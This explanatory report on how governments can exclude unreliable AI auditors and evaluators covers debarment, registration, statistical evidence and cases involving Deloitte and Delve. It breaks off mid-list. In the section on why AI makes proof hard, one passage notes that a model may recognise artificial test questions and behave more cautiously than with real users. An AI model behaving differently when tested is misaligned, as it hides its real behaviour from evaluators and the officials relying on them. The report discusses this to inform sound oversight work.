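# Keeping unreliable AI auditors and evaluators out of government work

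## AI auditors in public work and the tools for excluding them

An AI auditor is an outside firm or person that checks an AI system or its developer against a law, a standard or the developer's own commitments. An AI evaluator is an outside firm or person that tests what an AI system can do and how it behaves. Governments use the work of both. An agency may pay a firm to test a chatbot before its staff start using it, and a few recent laws require AI companies to hire auditors, whose findings officials and the public then rely on. Some auditors and evaluators will do bad work through carelessness, incompetence or dishonesty, and a government needs a way to stop depending on them. Its options range from giving one contract to somebody else to making it illegal for the firm to do the work at all.

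### What auditors and evaluators do

One example of an auditor's job is the annual audit that Illinois will require from 2028. In July 2026 the state enacted a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish a document describing how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping somebody build a biological weapon. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that each developer must also have an outside auditor examine once a year whether it has complied with the act and assess its internal controls. The auditor must write a report that explains every deviation found and recommends improvements. Much of this work involves checking records and procedures to see whether the company did what it had committed to do.

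An evaluator tests the AI system itself. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, test new models before release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that these tests have found safety problems that developers then fixed. A private evaluator working for a government would do similar work. It might give a model a few hundred requests for help with a cyberattack, count how often the model provides useful help, and report the rate and the test conditions.

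Auditing and evaluating overlap. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyzes an AI system or the organization running it, and "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true. An audit, in their usage, can include both, so one firm may well audit and evaluate for the same client. The difference between the two jobs matters most when someone has to show that the firm made a mistake. A second laboratory can often repeat an evaluator's test, but an auditor's mistake may lie in a file that the auditor misread or never asked to see.

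### Why a bad report does harm

Governments have learned not to rely on suppliers' own assurances. Schoemaker (2024), in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, describes how the US Defense Department at first let its contractors certify their own cybersecurity. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they were not meeting many of the required controls, including some of the most basic. An outside audit improves on self-certification only if the auditor is reliable.

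Suppose an agency wants a chatbot to answer questions about disability benefits, and hires an invented firm, Harbor Testing, to check its accuracy. Harbor tests too few questions, or copies the developer's own figures, and reports a low error rate. The agency puts the chatbot to work, and claimants get wrong answers. The agency has no good way to spot the problem, because it hired Harbor for expertise it lacked. If Harbor instead wrongly reported a high error rate, the agency might turn down a sound system.

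Brundage and colleagues argue that credible audits let companies and government agencies rely on a shared assessment of a system instead of each running its own tests. This saves work, but a single bad assessment can then mislead every office that uses it.

Outsiders are also poorly placed to catch the error because much of the evidence is confidential. In Illinois, the public will get a redacted copy of each audit report, but the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* exempts the state's copies of the full report and of the auditor's working papers from the freedom of information law. A weak audit may also help the wrong party in court. Under SB 813, a California law of September 2026, a company sued over harm from its AI model can point to an audit carried out under that law, which is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq's legal commentary *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation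 Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) calls the phrase unclear but reads it as a hint that courts may go easier on a company that had an audit.

Even good auditors can produce wrong reports. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, points out that it is still notoriously hard to build tests that reliably measure what the tester wants to measure. Findings also go stale because developers change their systems constantly, so a conclusion that was accurate when it was reached can mislead within days or weeks. A government that treated every wrong number as misconduct would punish honest evaluators too, and would probably soon have trouble finding any.

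### Who the customer is

Which tools a government can use depends mostly on who hires the auditor.

In a contracted evaluation, a government agency buys the testing or auditing. It picks the firm, writes the terms and receives the report, so it can also decide not to hire that firm again. Debarment, a ban on new government awards for a fixed period, has force in this setting because it cuts a firm off from a valuable customer. By Schoemaker's figures, the US government awards more than $760 billion in contracts a year, of which AI accounted for $3.3 billion in 2022.

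When a law requires an AI company to get an audit, as in Illinois, the company usually chooses and pays the auditor itself. If the federal government debarred Harbor Testing, the ban would not by itself stop an AI developer from hiring Harbor for its Illinois audit, because no federal money is involved. The state's penalties would not apply to Harbor either, because they fall on the developer. A developer that violates the law, for instance by failing to get an audit, can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

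An agency that buys a test for its own use generally wants accurate results, but a company that buys an audit because the law requires one may prefer a lenient auditor, and an auditor known for leniency could win business that way. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can already influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on their confidential information, and they want standard terms that would stop companies from shopping around for a favorable auditor.

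Reputation offers some protection. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed because it had signed off on the books of the energy company Enron. But by then the sign-off had already misled people. To act sooner, and in cases where it is not the customer, a government needs to require registration or a license that it can withdraw.

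Some audits fall between these two arrangements. The Defense Department has developed a certification program that requires suppliers handling sensitive information to pay for an outside cybersecurity assessment if they want certain contracts. Schoemaker puts the cost at about $37,000 a year for each company, compared with $14,300 for a self-assessment. After suppliers and agencies objected to the burden, the department revised its plan and cut the number of suppliers needing an audit from 221,286 to 78,085. The supplier hires the auditor, but the government still decides who gets the contract. Schoemaker wants something similar for AI, with outside auditors helping to check suppliers and the government giving final approval. An agency that keeps the final decision can decline to rely on an auditor it distrusts, even though the supplier hired that auditor.

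### Registration, accreditation and licensing

People use these words loosely, and a buyer who confuses them may trust a firm for no good reason. It helps to ask what a buyer would learn about Harbor Testing from each.

Registration puts a person on an official list, and only people on the list may do certain work. A buyer could use California's planned register to find Harbor's name and contact details, the laws under which it conducts audits, its certifications, the standards it applies and where to send a complaint. None of that shows that Harbor's tests are any good. The statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state to post a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

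Accreditation is a finding by a recognized body that an auditor or laboratory is competent for a stated kind of work. If Harbor were accredited to measure how accurately chatbots answer questions, the buyer would know that a qualified body had examined Harbor's method and found it sound. The accreditation would not cover testing whether a model can break into computer networks. Accreditation is not a license, so a rival without it could lawfully sell the same service unless a law or contract ruled that out. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program for auditors of the most advanced AI, with separate endorsements for specialties. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modeled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies.

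A license is official permission to do certain work, which a public authority grants after assessing an applicant's fitness and can later withdraw. If Harbor held one, the buyer would know that an authority had examined the firm before letting it start, and that working without the license would be illegal. The California Board of Accountancy, for example, licenses accountants, and the state's AI auditor law leaves it to the board to investigate accountants who break the AI auditing rules.

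California has also created a voluntary status, the independent verification organization (IVO), for auditors that demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks. The status is closer to accreditation than to a license because firms without it may still audit, even though the state confers it.

### The tools, from mildest to strictest

The mildest step is to refuse a firm one contract. The contracting officer, who awards and manages the contract for the government, gives the work to somebody else, and the firm can still bid for the next job or go to another agency. A department can also end all its own contracts with a firm while other agencies keep using it. The US Treasury did this in January 2026 to Booz Allen Hamilton, a large defense and technology contractor, after a former worker had gone to prison for leaking tax records. AP's *US Treasury Department ends contracts with Booz Allen Hamilton*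 (2026) reports that the 31 contracts were worth $4.8 million a year, and that the firm kept extensive work with the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. Its share price still fell from $102 to $91. Officials can also use a mild tool for reasons that have little to do with a firm's reliability, and AP placed the Treasury's decision among the Trump administration's efforts at retribution against perceived enemies.

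Suspension and debarment apply across the federal government. Suspension is a temporary ban on new awards while officials investigate the facts. Debarment follows notice and a chance to respond, and typically lasts three years, according to Holland & Knight's *Understanding Procurement-Based Suspension And Debarment In Federal Contracting* (2026). An agency's debarring official imposes both, and may do so only to protect the government, not to punish the firm. The test is present responsibility, meaning whether the government can trust the firm with public business now, whatever it did before.

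Removing an auditor from a register or revoking its license also affects work that the government does not buy. In California, the agency that runs the register will be able to remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. The firm could then no longer sell the audits that the register covers, even to a company that wanted to hire it. Losing a license has a similar effect, but the firm would also have to pass a new fitness assessment before it could return.

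| Tool | Who uses it | What it stops | Usable against an AI auditor in the US in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing one contract | The contracting officer | One award | Yes |
| Suspension | The debarring official | New federal awards, during an investigation | Yes |
| Debarment | The debarring official | New federal awards, typically for three years | Yes |
| Removal from a register | The agency that keeps the register | Audits that the register covers, whoever pays | Not yet |
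| Loss of a license | The licensing authority | All the licensed work, whoever pays | No license exists yet |

This ranking by severity is rough, because a sanction's effect depends on where a firm gets its income. Debarment could ruin an evaluator that relies on federal contracts but would hardly affect one that sells only to AI companies. Removal from a state register could ruin the second firm but would hardly affect the first.

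### Where things stand in late 2026

Illinois is the only state that has ordered developers of the most advanced AI models to undergo outside audits, starting in 2028. California will require independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026).

California has also enacted the only state register of AI auditors, but it is not yet running. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the responsible agency until December 1, 2027 to open it. California does not require audits of the most advanced developers, and the state that does require them lets the developer choose its auditor. Virginia is studying whether to license AI auditors, and a federal license has only been proposed, in a bill called the FRONTIER Act.

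No government is known to have debarred an AI auditor or removed one from a register. An agency may have turned one down for a contract, but such decisions seldom make the news.

The nearest case involves an AI developer and a different legal power. In February 2026 the US Defense Secretary designated Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a "supply chain risk", and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Mondaq's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) traces the dispute to Anthropic's refusal to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Next Web reported that by October a federal appeals court had upheld the designation by two votes to one and Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. The dispute was over terms of use, and nobody had to show that Anthropic's work was unreliable,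 so the case doesn't help establish how bad an AI auditor's work must be before a government may exclude the firm.

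## Establishing that an auditor is unreliable

Excluding an auditor by any method requires evidence that its work can't be trusted, and harsher sanctions require stronger evidence. A contracting officer may pass over a firm because its last report was sloppy. A debarring official generally has to find that the misconduct more likely than not happened, and may have to defend that finding against a firm whose survival is at stake. The type of failing also matters. A firm that invented its results will be hard to trust again, but one that made a mistake and promptly admitted it may be a safer choice than a rival whose work nobody has checked.

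### The failings and the evidence for them

Inventing results is probably an auditor's most serious failing and, with the right records, among the easiest to prove. Suppose the fictional firm Harbor Testing reports that it put 2,000 questions to the benefits chatbot. Each question should leave an entry in the chatbot's log and a saved answer in Harbor's files. If the log holds only 300 questions from Harbor's account, Harbor has to explain the other 1,700. Copying the developer's results can also leave evidence, such as the developer's typing errors in Harbor's tables. For an audit that consists of reading documents and interviewing staff, officials would instead check the working papers, the auditor's own records of what it checked and how. Officials can prove that results were invented or copied without settling the chatbot's true error rate, so the case can support debarment or removal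 from a register.

People inside an audit firm are often the first to know about its misconduct. Australia's corporate regulator examined 558 audit complaints from the files of the four biggest accounting firms and found 35 that raised questions about the conduct of a legally required audit or the misuse of client information. The Straits Times' *Australian regulator finds more suspected audit misconduct at Big Four firms* (2026) reports that the most common concerns involved work that staff had falsified, documented inaccurately or recorded without adequate evidence. The firms had handled some of the complaints as workplace matters, so a government that relies on auditors to report their own misconduct could wait a long time to learn of it.

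Officials also have to work out whether the fault lies with one person or with the whole firm. Australia's Department of Finance faced that question over incidents at McNair yellowSquares, a market research firm that it suspended from a panel of government suppliers in August 2024. An independent report, commissioned by McNair, blamed an employee who had acted outside company policy. McNair dismissed the employee, and its managing director resigned. The firm also introduced spot checks by supervisors, better data validation and GPS tracking on devices. The department lifted the suspension after about a year, according to its *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), a briefing for a parliamentary hearing.

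Evidence of a hidden conflict of interest is usually found outside the test files, in share registers, payment records or a job offer to the lead auditor. A fee from the company under audit is also a conflict of interest, but not a hidden one. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 comparison of nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues rated auditors chosen by the audited company as lenient. That rating is an idealized summary of earlier research, so it can't show that a particular auditor went easy on a client. A field experiment in Gujarat, India, has tested the effect on real auditors.

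Governments can make hidden conflicts much easier to prove by requiring auditors to declare their financial ties, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. If Harbor signs a declaration and leaves out its shares in the chatbot's developer, the false declaration is a serious offense in itself. Officials then don't have to prove that the shares changed the result, which they could rarely do.

A competent reader can spot an evaluator's lack of skill in its working papers. Many AI tests use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with agreed scoring. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes several ways they mislead. A model may have seen the questions during training, which inflates its score. The questions may also poorly represent the real job, as when a tester uses a bar exam to judge how well a model does legal work. A capable evaluator looks for these problems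 and records what it did about them.

An agency could also give Harbor a chatbot with twenty planted faults and count how many Harbor finds. A poor score would justify refusing Harbor that kind of contract, or withdrawing its accreditation for that specialty. Debarment seems excessive for a weakness that training can fix, unless the firm keeps selling work it knows it can't do.

A breach of confidentiality is different because the auditor's report may still be accurate. AI auditors may need to see a model's internals and a company's training methods, which could be very valuable to a competitor if leaked. Access logs can show who opened a file but may not show what they did with it, so whistleblowers matter here too. In March 2026 an Australian senator made public a whistleblower's allegations that staff at the accounting firm KPMG had misused confidential client information to bid for new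 audit contracts. The Straits Times' *Review finds KPMG Australia mishandled whistleblower claims, pause on government work extended* (2026) reports that a government-commissioned review later found KPMG had treated the complaint mainly as an employment matter and paid too little attention to whether it might be accurate.

KPMG agreed not to bid for new federal work until February 2027, extending a pause that had begun in June. Federal work accounted for A$207.1 million, or 9.5%, of its revenue in the 2026 financial year. The reviewer advised against treating KPMG as permanently unsuitable, but recommended that it not bid again until independent checks showed that its reforms were changing behavior.

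Honest error can look like any of these failings from the outside. A careful evaluator that reached a wrong answer will normally have kept its questions, scoring rules and reasons for choosing them, and will correct the report when somebody points out the mistake. The right response to an honest error is a correction, perhaps with a repeat test at the firm's expense, because a ban would teach other evaluators to hide their mistakes.

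Officials should be careful about treating an incident after a clean report as proof of bad work. Suppose Harbor asks the chatbot 300 questions and correctly reports that it gave no dangerous answers. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer in 1% of conversations would pass that test about 5% of the time. With 100,000 conversations a month, it would give about 1,000 dangerous answers, even though Harbor had done nothing wrong. An incident is stronger evidence of bad work if Harbor had agreed to test for that harm and the developer hadn't changed the chatbot since the test.

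The direction of a firm's errors can also suggest bias. Honest mistakes should sometimes hurt the client and sometimes help it. If the two were equally likely, eight independent mistakes would all favor the client only 1 time in 256.

### Why AI makes proof hard

An official who suspects a financial auditor of bad work can check the audit file against long-established rules. AI auditing has few such rules, and Brundage and colleagues call even the standards for how AI companies should work with outside assessors "nascent". Harbor could therefore answer almost any criticism by saying it had broken no rule. An agency can partly solve this by writing the audit method into the contract, so that the dispute is about whether Harbor followed it.

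Because AI systems change constantly, it is also hard to check a report by having someone else test the same system again. Two months after Harbor's report, the chatbot may have changed, and if it has, a different result would prove nothing about Harbor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. This would at least show whether the two tests were comparable. Keeping an unchanged copy of the system for the second tester would be better, though the developer may not agree.

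Even on the same system, results depend heavily on how hard the tester tries. Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of computer network on 5% of its attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will probably conclude that the model can't do it, while a tester who allows fifty has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one success. Better tools or more carefully worded instructions can have a similar effect. Both testers may be honest, but the less thorough test makes the model look safer, which suits a developer that wants a clean report. A contract should therefore state the number of attempts and the tools, and require Harbor to save the exact instructions it gave the model.

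Luck adds to the variation. Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of benefit questions wrong, and two laboratories each ask it 200 different questions. Their reported error rates will be within about six percentage points of each other 19 times out of 20. One laboratory could therefore report 8% and the other 13% without either making a mistake. With 2,000 questions each, the gap would usually be under two points. If the agency's limit were 10%, the two laboratories with 200 questions each would disagree about half the time on whether the chatbot passed. They would almost never disagree about a chatbot with a true error rate of 5%. A laboratory that tests many borderline systems will therefore look less reliable than it is.

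A model may also behave differently during testing, for instance by recognizing an artificial question and answering more cautiously than it would with a real claimant. Re-testing doesn't solve this, because two laboratories using similar artificial questions can reach the same wrong result. Ho and colleagues similarly note that benchmarks can't capture real conditions such as users' follow-up questions or deliberate attempts to trick the system. An evaluator that missed a fault because the model behaved well in every available test has made an honest error, unless the evaluator had promised to monitor the model in use.

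Sometimes a contract forbids the second test. Ho and colleagues describe a law school, with AI governance experts on its faculty, that nearly licensed an AI product on terms prohibiting any "test or review". Last-minute negotiations removed the clause. US federal guidance requires agencies to avoid contracts that stop them from testing and monitoring the AI they buy, so an agency should normally be able to reserve the right to check Harbor's work.

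### How much a run of re-tests can prove

Since one disagreement is only weak evidence that an auditor is unreliable, an agency might count disagreements over several re-tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest auditor disagrees with a re-test 10% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. If the agency re-tests eight of each firm's reports and flags any firm with three or more disagreements, an honest firm has about a 3.8% chance of being flagged and a bad one about 68%.

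That sounds like a good test, but most firms are honest, and even a small error rate among many honest firms adds up. In a market with 45 honest firms and 5 bad ones, the agency would flag about 1.7 honest firms and 3.4 bad ones, so a flag would be right about two times in three. Other rules give different results:

| Rule for flagging a firm | Honest firms flagged, of 45 | Bad firms flagged, of 5 | Share of flags that are right |
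|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more disagreements in 8 | 8.4 | 4.5 | 35% |
| 3 or more in 8 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 67% |
| 4 or more in 8 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 90% |
| 3 or more in 8, then again in 8 new re-tests | 0.1 | 2.3 | 97% |

Under a "more likely than not" standard (over 50%), the three-disagreement rule would seem to be enough to conclude that a flagged firm is bad. An official might reasonably object that relying on it would be wrong, because one in three flagged firms would be honest. That share also depends on how many firms are bad, which nobody knows in advance. If 2 of the 50 firms were bad, only 43% of flags would be right, and the same eight re-tests would no longer meet the standard.

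The calculation also assumes that honest firms all disagree with re-tests at the same rate. If an honest firm specializes in borderline systems and disagrees 20% of the time, its chance of being flagged rises from 3.8% to about 20%. A disagreement also doesn't show which tester was wrong.

A flag is best used as a reason to demand the firm's working papers and logs, which can show what went wrong. A flag alone might justify giving the next contract to another firm, but it is weak support for debarment, because some honest firms will show the same pattern. Checking all 50 firms this way would take 400 re-tests, so an agency would probably start with firms that had already drawn complaints.

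### Deloitte's review of an automated welfare system

The best-documented recent case of a government acting on a flawed review is from Australia. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which applies automated penalties to people on welfare. Deloitte had to compare the system's code with the law and official policy, and advise whether the system was working as intended. Much of the work in this software audit resembled an AI audit. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, and the department published it.

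Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that a Deloitte report for the Australian government cited a colleague's book that he had never heard of. The book didn't exist. Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors* reports that Rudge found up to 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a federal judge. He considered the quotation more serious than the false references because the government relied on the report to check whether it was complying with the law.

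Rudge alerted the press, and the department received a journalist's questions on August 22. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released its correspondence with Deloitte. The firm had permission to use AI tools to analyze the code. But Deloitte explained in a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025) that its staff had also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. Deloitte's review of the AI output had caught some of the errors but missed others.

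In the same letter, Deloitte wrote that it had told the department the nature and cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, disputed this, replying that Deloitte had apologized for the errors but had never attributed them to AI. She asked the firm to correct the record. She also demanded repayment of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, on the grounds that the report fell short of professional standards and that Deloitte's staff, as the firm acknowledged, hadn't followed its policy on telling clients about AI use.

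Deloitte repaid the instalment, about 22% of its fee of roughly A$440,000, and supplied a corrected report, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published in October. The firm maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. The department replaced the report again in February 2026 to make further corrections, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

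The false citations, which an outsider could check in a library, were strong proof that Deloitte's quality control had failed. They did not show whether the firm's analysis of the code was right, because testing that would have meant repeating at least some of the work.

The government did not ban Deloitte at the time. According to the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), finance officials told senators that they had learned of the errors from the media, and called Deloitte's conduct "troubling" but not unethical. The partner responsible left the firm, according to HCAMag's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company*. By December 2025 the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers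 Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). The government's regular reports on breaches of its supplier code listed none up to February 2026, but they cover only consultancy contracts worth A$2 million or more, and the welfare review was worth less than that.

A second flawed report brought a stronger response. In October 2026 Western Australia demanded back the A$166,000 it had paid Deloitte for a report on merging three universities. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes fake references and wrong sums in the report. Soon afterwards the state barred Deloitte for three months from two supplier lists that cover most of the firm's government work, according to HeadTopics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*. Officials accepted that the errors hadn't changed the report's main findings, so the state acted on poor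 professional standards without having to show that the conclusions were wrong.

Professional discipline can fail on a technicality even when a complaint looks serious. In May 2026 the accounting body of Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province, told a complainant that it could not investigate a Deloitte report for the provincial government because the province's contract was with Deloitte Inc., a separate legal entity from Deloitte LLP (Canadian Accountant, 2026).

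### The allegations against Delve

The allegations against Delve, a US startup, are much more serious, but the public proof is weaker. Delve sold software that helps companies obtain compliance certificates, mainly SOC 2 reports, which companies show customers as evidence that they keep data safe. Getting a SOC 2 report normally takes six to twelve months, but Delve promised one in days, with AI agents gathering the evidence. Investors valued the company at about $300 million.

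In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver (2026), alleged in *Delve* that the company was producing fake evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions for them, and that audit firms willing to go along then approved the reports. If that is true, the outside audits were worthless, because the company that prepared the clients had also decided the results.

The evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of confidential draft reports. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026), a blog post from another company in the compliance business, describes drafts with the conclusions already written. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical and shared the same typo. Auditors commonly use templates, so identical wording isn't damning on its own. Identical test results for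 companies with different systems would be, and so would conclusions that predate the evidence. An investigator could settle both points by comparing the dates in the auditors' working papers with the dates clients supplied their records.

Delve denied fabricating reports, and its chief executive called the allegations misleading. Later that month, a Delve employee gave DeepDelver internal screenshots and videos, according to DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files* (2026). The employee's name did not become public, which protects the source but makes the material harder for a debarring official to use. The official would want to know who made the recordings and to give Delve a chance to respond.

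The first sanctions came from private parties. Y Combinator, the startup program that had backed Delve, asked the company to leave and removed it from its directory. Hills reported, while the allegations were still in dispute, that Y Combinator's head, Garry Tan, attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust. An investor can act on lost trust without proving fraud, but the class action lawsuit that followed will require evidence.

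A government would also have to decide whom to exclude. Delve sold the software, but outside auditors signed the reports. Debarring only Delve would leave those auditors free to approve the next company's paperwork, so the investigation would have to cover their files as well.

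## Turning an evaluator down for one contract

A US contracting officer can keep a doubtful evaluator off a single job without starting a debarment. The officer's powers come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, chiefly Part 9 on contractors' qualifications. The FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, began rewriting all of it in 2025 and posted new text for agencies to adopt before the formal rulemaking. Virtually all of them have done so, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The Defense Department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* has required its contracting officers to use the new Part 9 since February 17, 2026. In September the council proposed a formal version with further changes. In November a White House budget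 official described the rewrite as "in the middle of being completed", according to MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026). Officers therefore work from the text posted as *FAR Overhaul*, although the codified regulation still has older wording.

### Conditions for bidding

An agency's earliest chance to turn an evaluator down comes before anyone bids, when it can require bidders to prove their competence, for instance with an accreditation in measuring how accurately chatbots answer questions. If it does this through a formal qualification requirement, the agency head must first explain in writing why the requirement is necessary, why bidders have to meet it before the award, and what meeting it is likely to cost them. The requirement must be the least restrictive one that serves the purpose, and the agency must promptly give specific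 reasons to any firm that fails it.

The contracting officer must still consider a bid from an evaluator without the required certificate, such as the fictional Harbor Testing, if it can show that it meets the standard or will by the award date. The agency need not delay the award while Harbor gets ready. Where no suitable accreditation exists, the agency could use a practical test, such as finding faults planted in a chatbot. If it hires an outside firm to run the test, it must choose one that doesn't stand to gain from a shortage of qualified rivals. In a field as small as AI evaluation, that may rule out the most experienced firms. Agencies have to re-examine a qualification requirement only every seven years, which is far too slow for AI testing, so a sensible agency would set an earlier date.

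### The bidder's record

For contracts above the simplified acquisition threshold, the value below which agencies may use simpler procedures, the officer must check FAPIIS, a federal database. It holds other agencies' reviews of the firm's work, past exclusions, contracts ended for default, and earlier findings that the firm was unfit. *FAR Overhaul* also allows officers to consult publications and the firm's customers, which helps when an evaluator has published widely but never held a federal contract.

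The officer has to judge how relevant each entry is. A poor review of Harbor's staff training courses would be weak evidence about its chatbot testing. The officer cannot find Harbor acceptable or unacceptable solely because it lacks relevant experience, so a new evaluator can win work if it has other evidence of its skill.

When an agency scores bids partly on past work, the officer can rate Harbor below a rival and choose the rival without anyone declaring Harbor unfit. This works only if a better bidder competes.

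### An evaluator that also works for the vendor

A firm with an excellent record may still have a reason to slant its findings. An organizational conflict of interest exists when a firm's other work could bias its judgment or give it an unfair advantage over other bidders. Congress ordered new rules on such conflicts in 2022, after a public outcry over a consultancy that had advised both drug companies and the drug regulator, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The FAR Council proposed the rules in the Federal Register (2025), but the FAR overhaul left them out. The council plans to issue a policy later, according to Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*. Its September 2026 proposal made no substantive changes, so the older rules still apply.

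Suppose an agency wants an outside test of its benefits chatbot. Harbor bids $400,000, the lowest price, and a rival with similar skills bids $520,000. But Harbor's consulting arm earns $900,000 a year advising the chatbot's seller, a fictional company called Calder Systems.

The FAR's general principle covers any conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgment. In a similar FAR example, a contractor that helps a regulator process license applications should not consult for the applicants during that work or for a reasonable period afterwards. The FAR's specific rule on evaluators doesn't quite fit this case, because it bars a firm from evaluating its own offers, or a competitor's, without safeguards, and Harbor is neither Calder nor Calder's competitor.

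The FAR requires the officer to award the contract to the apparent winner unless there is a conflict of interest that the parties can't avoid or mitigate. Before turning Harbor down, the officer must give it notice, reasons and a reasonable chance to respond. The officer can then exclude Harbor, accept a plan that reduces the conflict, or ask for a waiver.

Excluding Harbor is the best choice in this case. Harbor earns more than twice as much each year from Calder as it would from the test, and the agency would have trouble spotting a lenient result. Hiring the rival costs $120,000 more, which seems a fair price for a credible report. The main argument against exclusion is that skilled evaluators are scarce and AI vendors are their natural customers, so an agency that always excluded firms with such clients might end up with less competent testers.

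A mitigation plan makes more sense if the rival can't start for six months. Harbor could offer to put its consultants and testers in separate teams. That would protect confidential information but do little to reduce bias, because the same owners profit from both teams. Harbor could drop Calder as a client, but it would hardly give up $900,000 a year for a $400,000 job. A better plan would take the judgment calls away from Harbor. Agency staff would write the questions and scoring rules, Harbor would run the test, and another laboratory would score the answers again. This costs more, and the agency needs enough expertise to write a good test.

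A waiver lets the award go ahead despite the conflict. The request must describe the extent of the conflict in writing, and the agency head, or a senior official delegated by the head, must approve it. A waiver is defensible if the chatbot is already giving claimants wrong answers and only Harbor can test it soon. Even then, the agency should publish the conflict alongside the results so readers can discount them.

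Agencies can avoid much of this by acting early. Officers must look for significant conflicts before inviting bids, and with approval they can state in the invitation that no firm advising Calder may win. They can also restrict the winner's later work for Calder, but only until a stated date or event.

### Finding a bidder not responsible

To refuse a firm that would otherwise have won, the contracting officer makes a formal finding that it is "not responsible." The bidder must show that it has the money, skills, controls, performance record and integrity for the job. If the evidence doesn't clearly show this, the officer must refuse the firm and sign a finding that states the grounds.

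Recent poor work makes a refusal easier. Under the current text, the officer must presume that a firm is not responsible if it is, or recently has been, deficient in performing a contract, unless the causes were beyond its control or it has taken corrective action. The September proposal would apply the presumption only to "seriously" deficient firms and would require "meaningful" corrective action, according to Wiley. Officers would also consider how many contracts were involved and the overall pattern of performance. One sloppy report might be enough to raise the presumption against Harbor today, but probably wouldn't be under the proposal.

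If the finding concerns performance or integrity and the contract is above the threshold, the officer must post it within three working days in FAPIIS, where other agencies can see it. It normally becomes public two weeks later. The next officer who considers Harbor for a large enough contract must take the finding into account, ask Harbor for more information, and alert the debarring official if the matter seems serious enough.

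Contracting officers who skip required steps may have to start again. In 1976 a Texas federal court held that the Air Force had broken its own regulations when it found Shermco not responsible. According to the Northern District of Texas in *Shermco Industries v. Secretary of the Air Force* (1984), the 1976 court returned the parties to their positions before the finding but did not choose who won the contract.

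### The Small Business Administration's power to overrule

Many AI evaluators are small firms, and an officer who finds a small firm not responsible must refer the case to the Small Business Administration (SBA). If the SBA disagrees, it issues a Certificate of Competency, and the officer must award the contract to the firm. Under the Small Business Act, the SBA's review covers integrity as well as skill and finances.

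The SBA may know little about AI testing, so a vague complaint that Harbor's methods were weak could easily fail there. An officer would do better to send evidence that a non-specialist can follow, such as missing logs or a list of planted faults that Harbor failed to find. The referral can also protect the agency. In *Far West Meats*, a case about contracts for meat products, the Government Accountability Office, which decides protests from losing bidders, found that referring the case to the SBA had cured the buying agency's earlier procedural errors.

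Whether a small evaluator gets this review depends on why the officer turned it down:

| Reason for turning the firm down | What the agency owes the firm first | Does a small firm's case go to the SBA? |
|---|---|---|
| It fails a qualification requirement | A chance to qualify, and specific reasons if it fails | The officer need not refer it |
| A rival has a better record | A fair comparison | No |
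| It has a conflict of interest | Notice, reasons and a chance to respond | The conflict rules don't call for it |
| It is not responsible | Notice of the charges, if they concern integrity and in effect shut the firm out of government work | Yes |

### Terms to put in the contract

An agency that hires Harbor will need evidence if the work turns out badly, and it has to secure that evidence when it signs the contract. Four terms would cover most of what it needs:

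1. Harbor will keep every question, answer, score, log and instruction from the test for five years, with notes explaining its choices. It will give the agency a full copy within ten days of a request.
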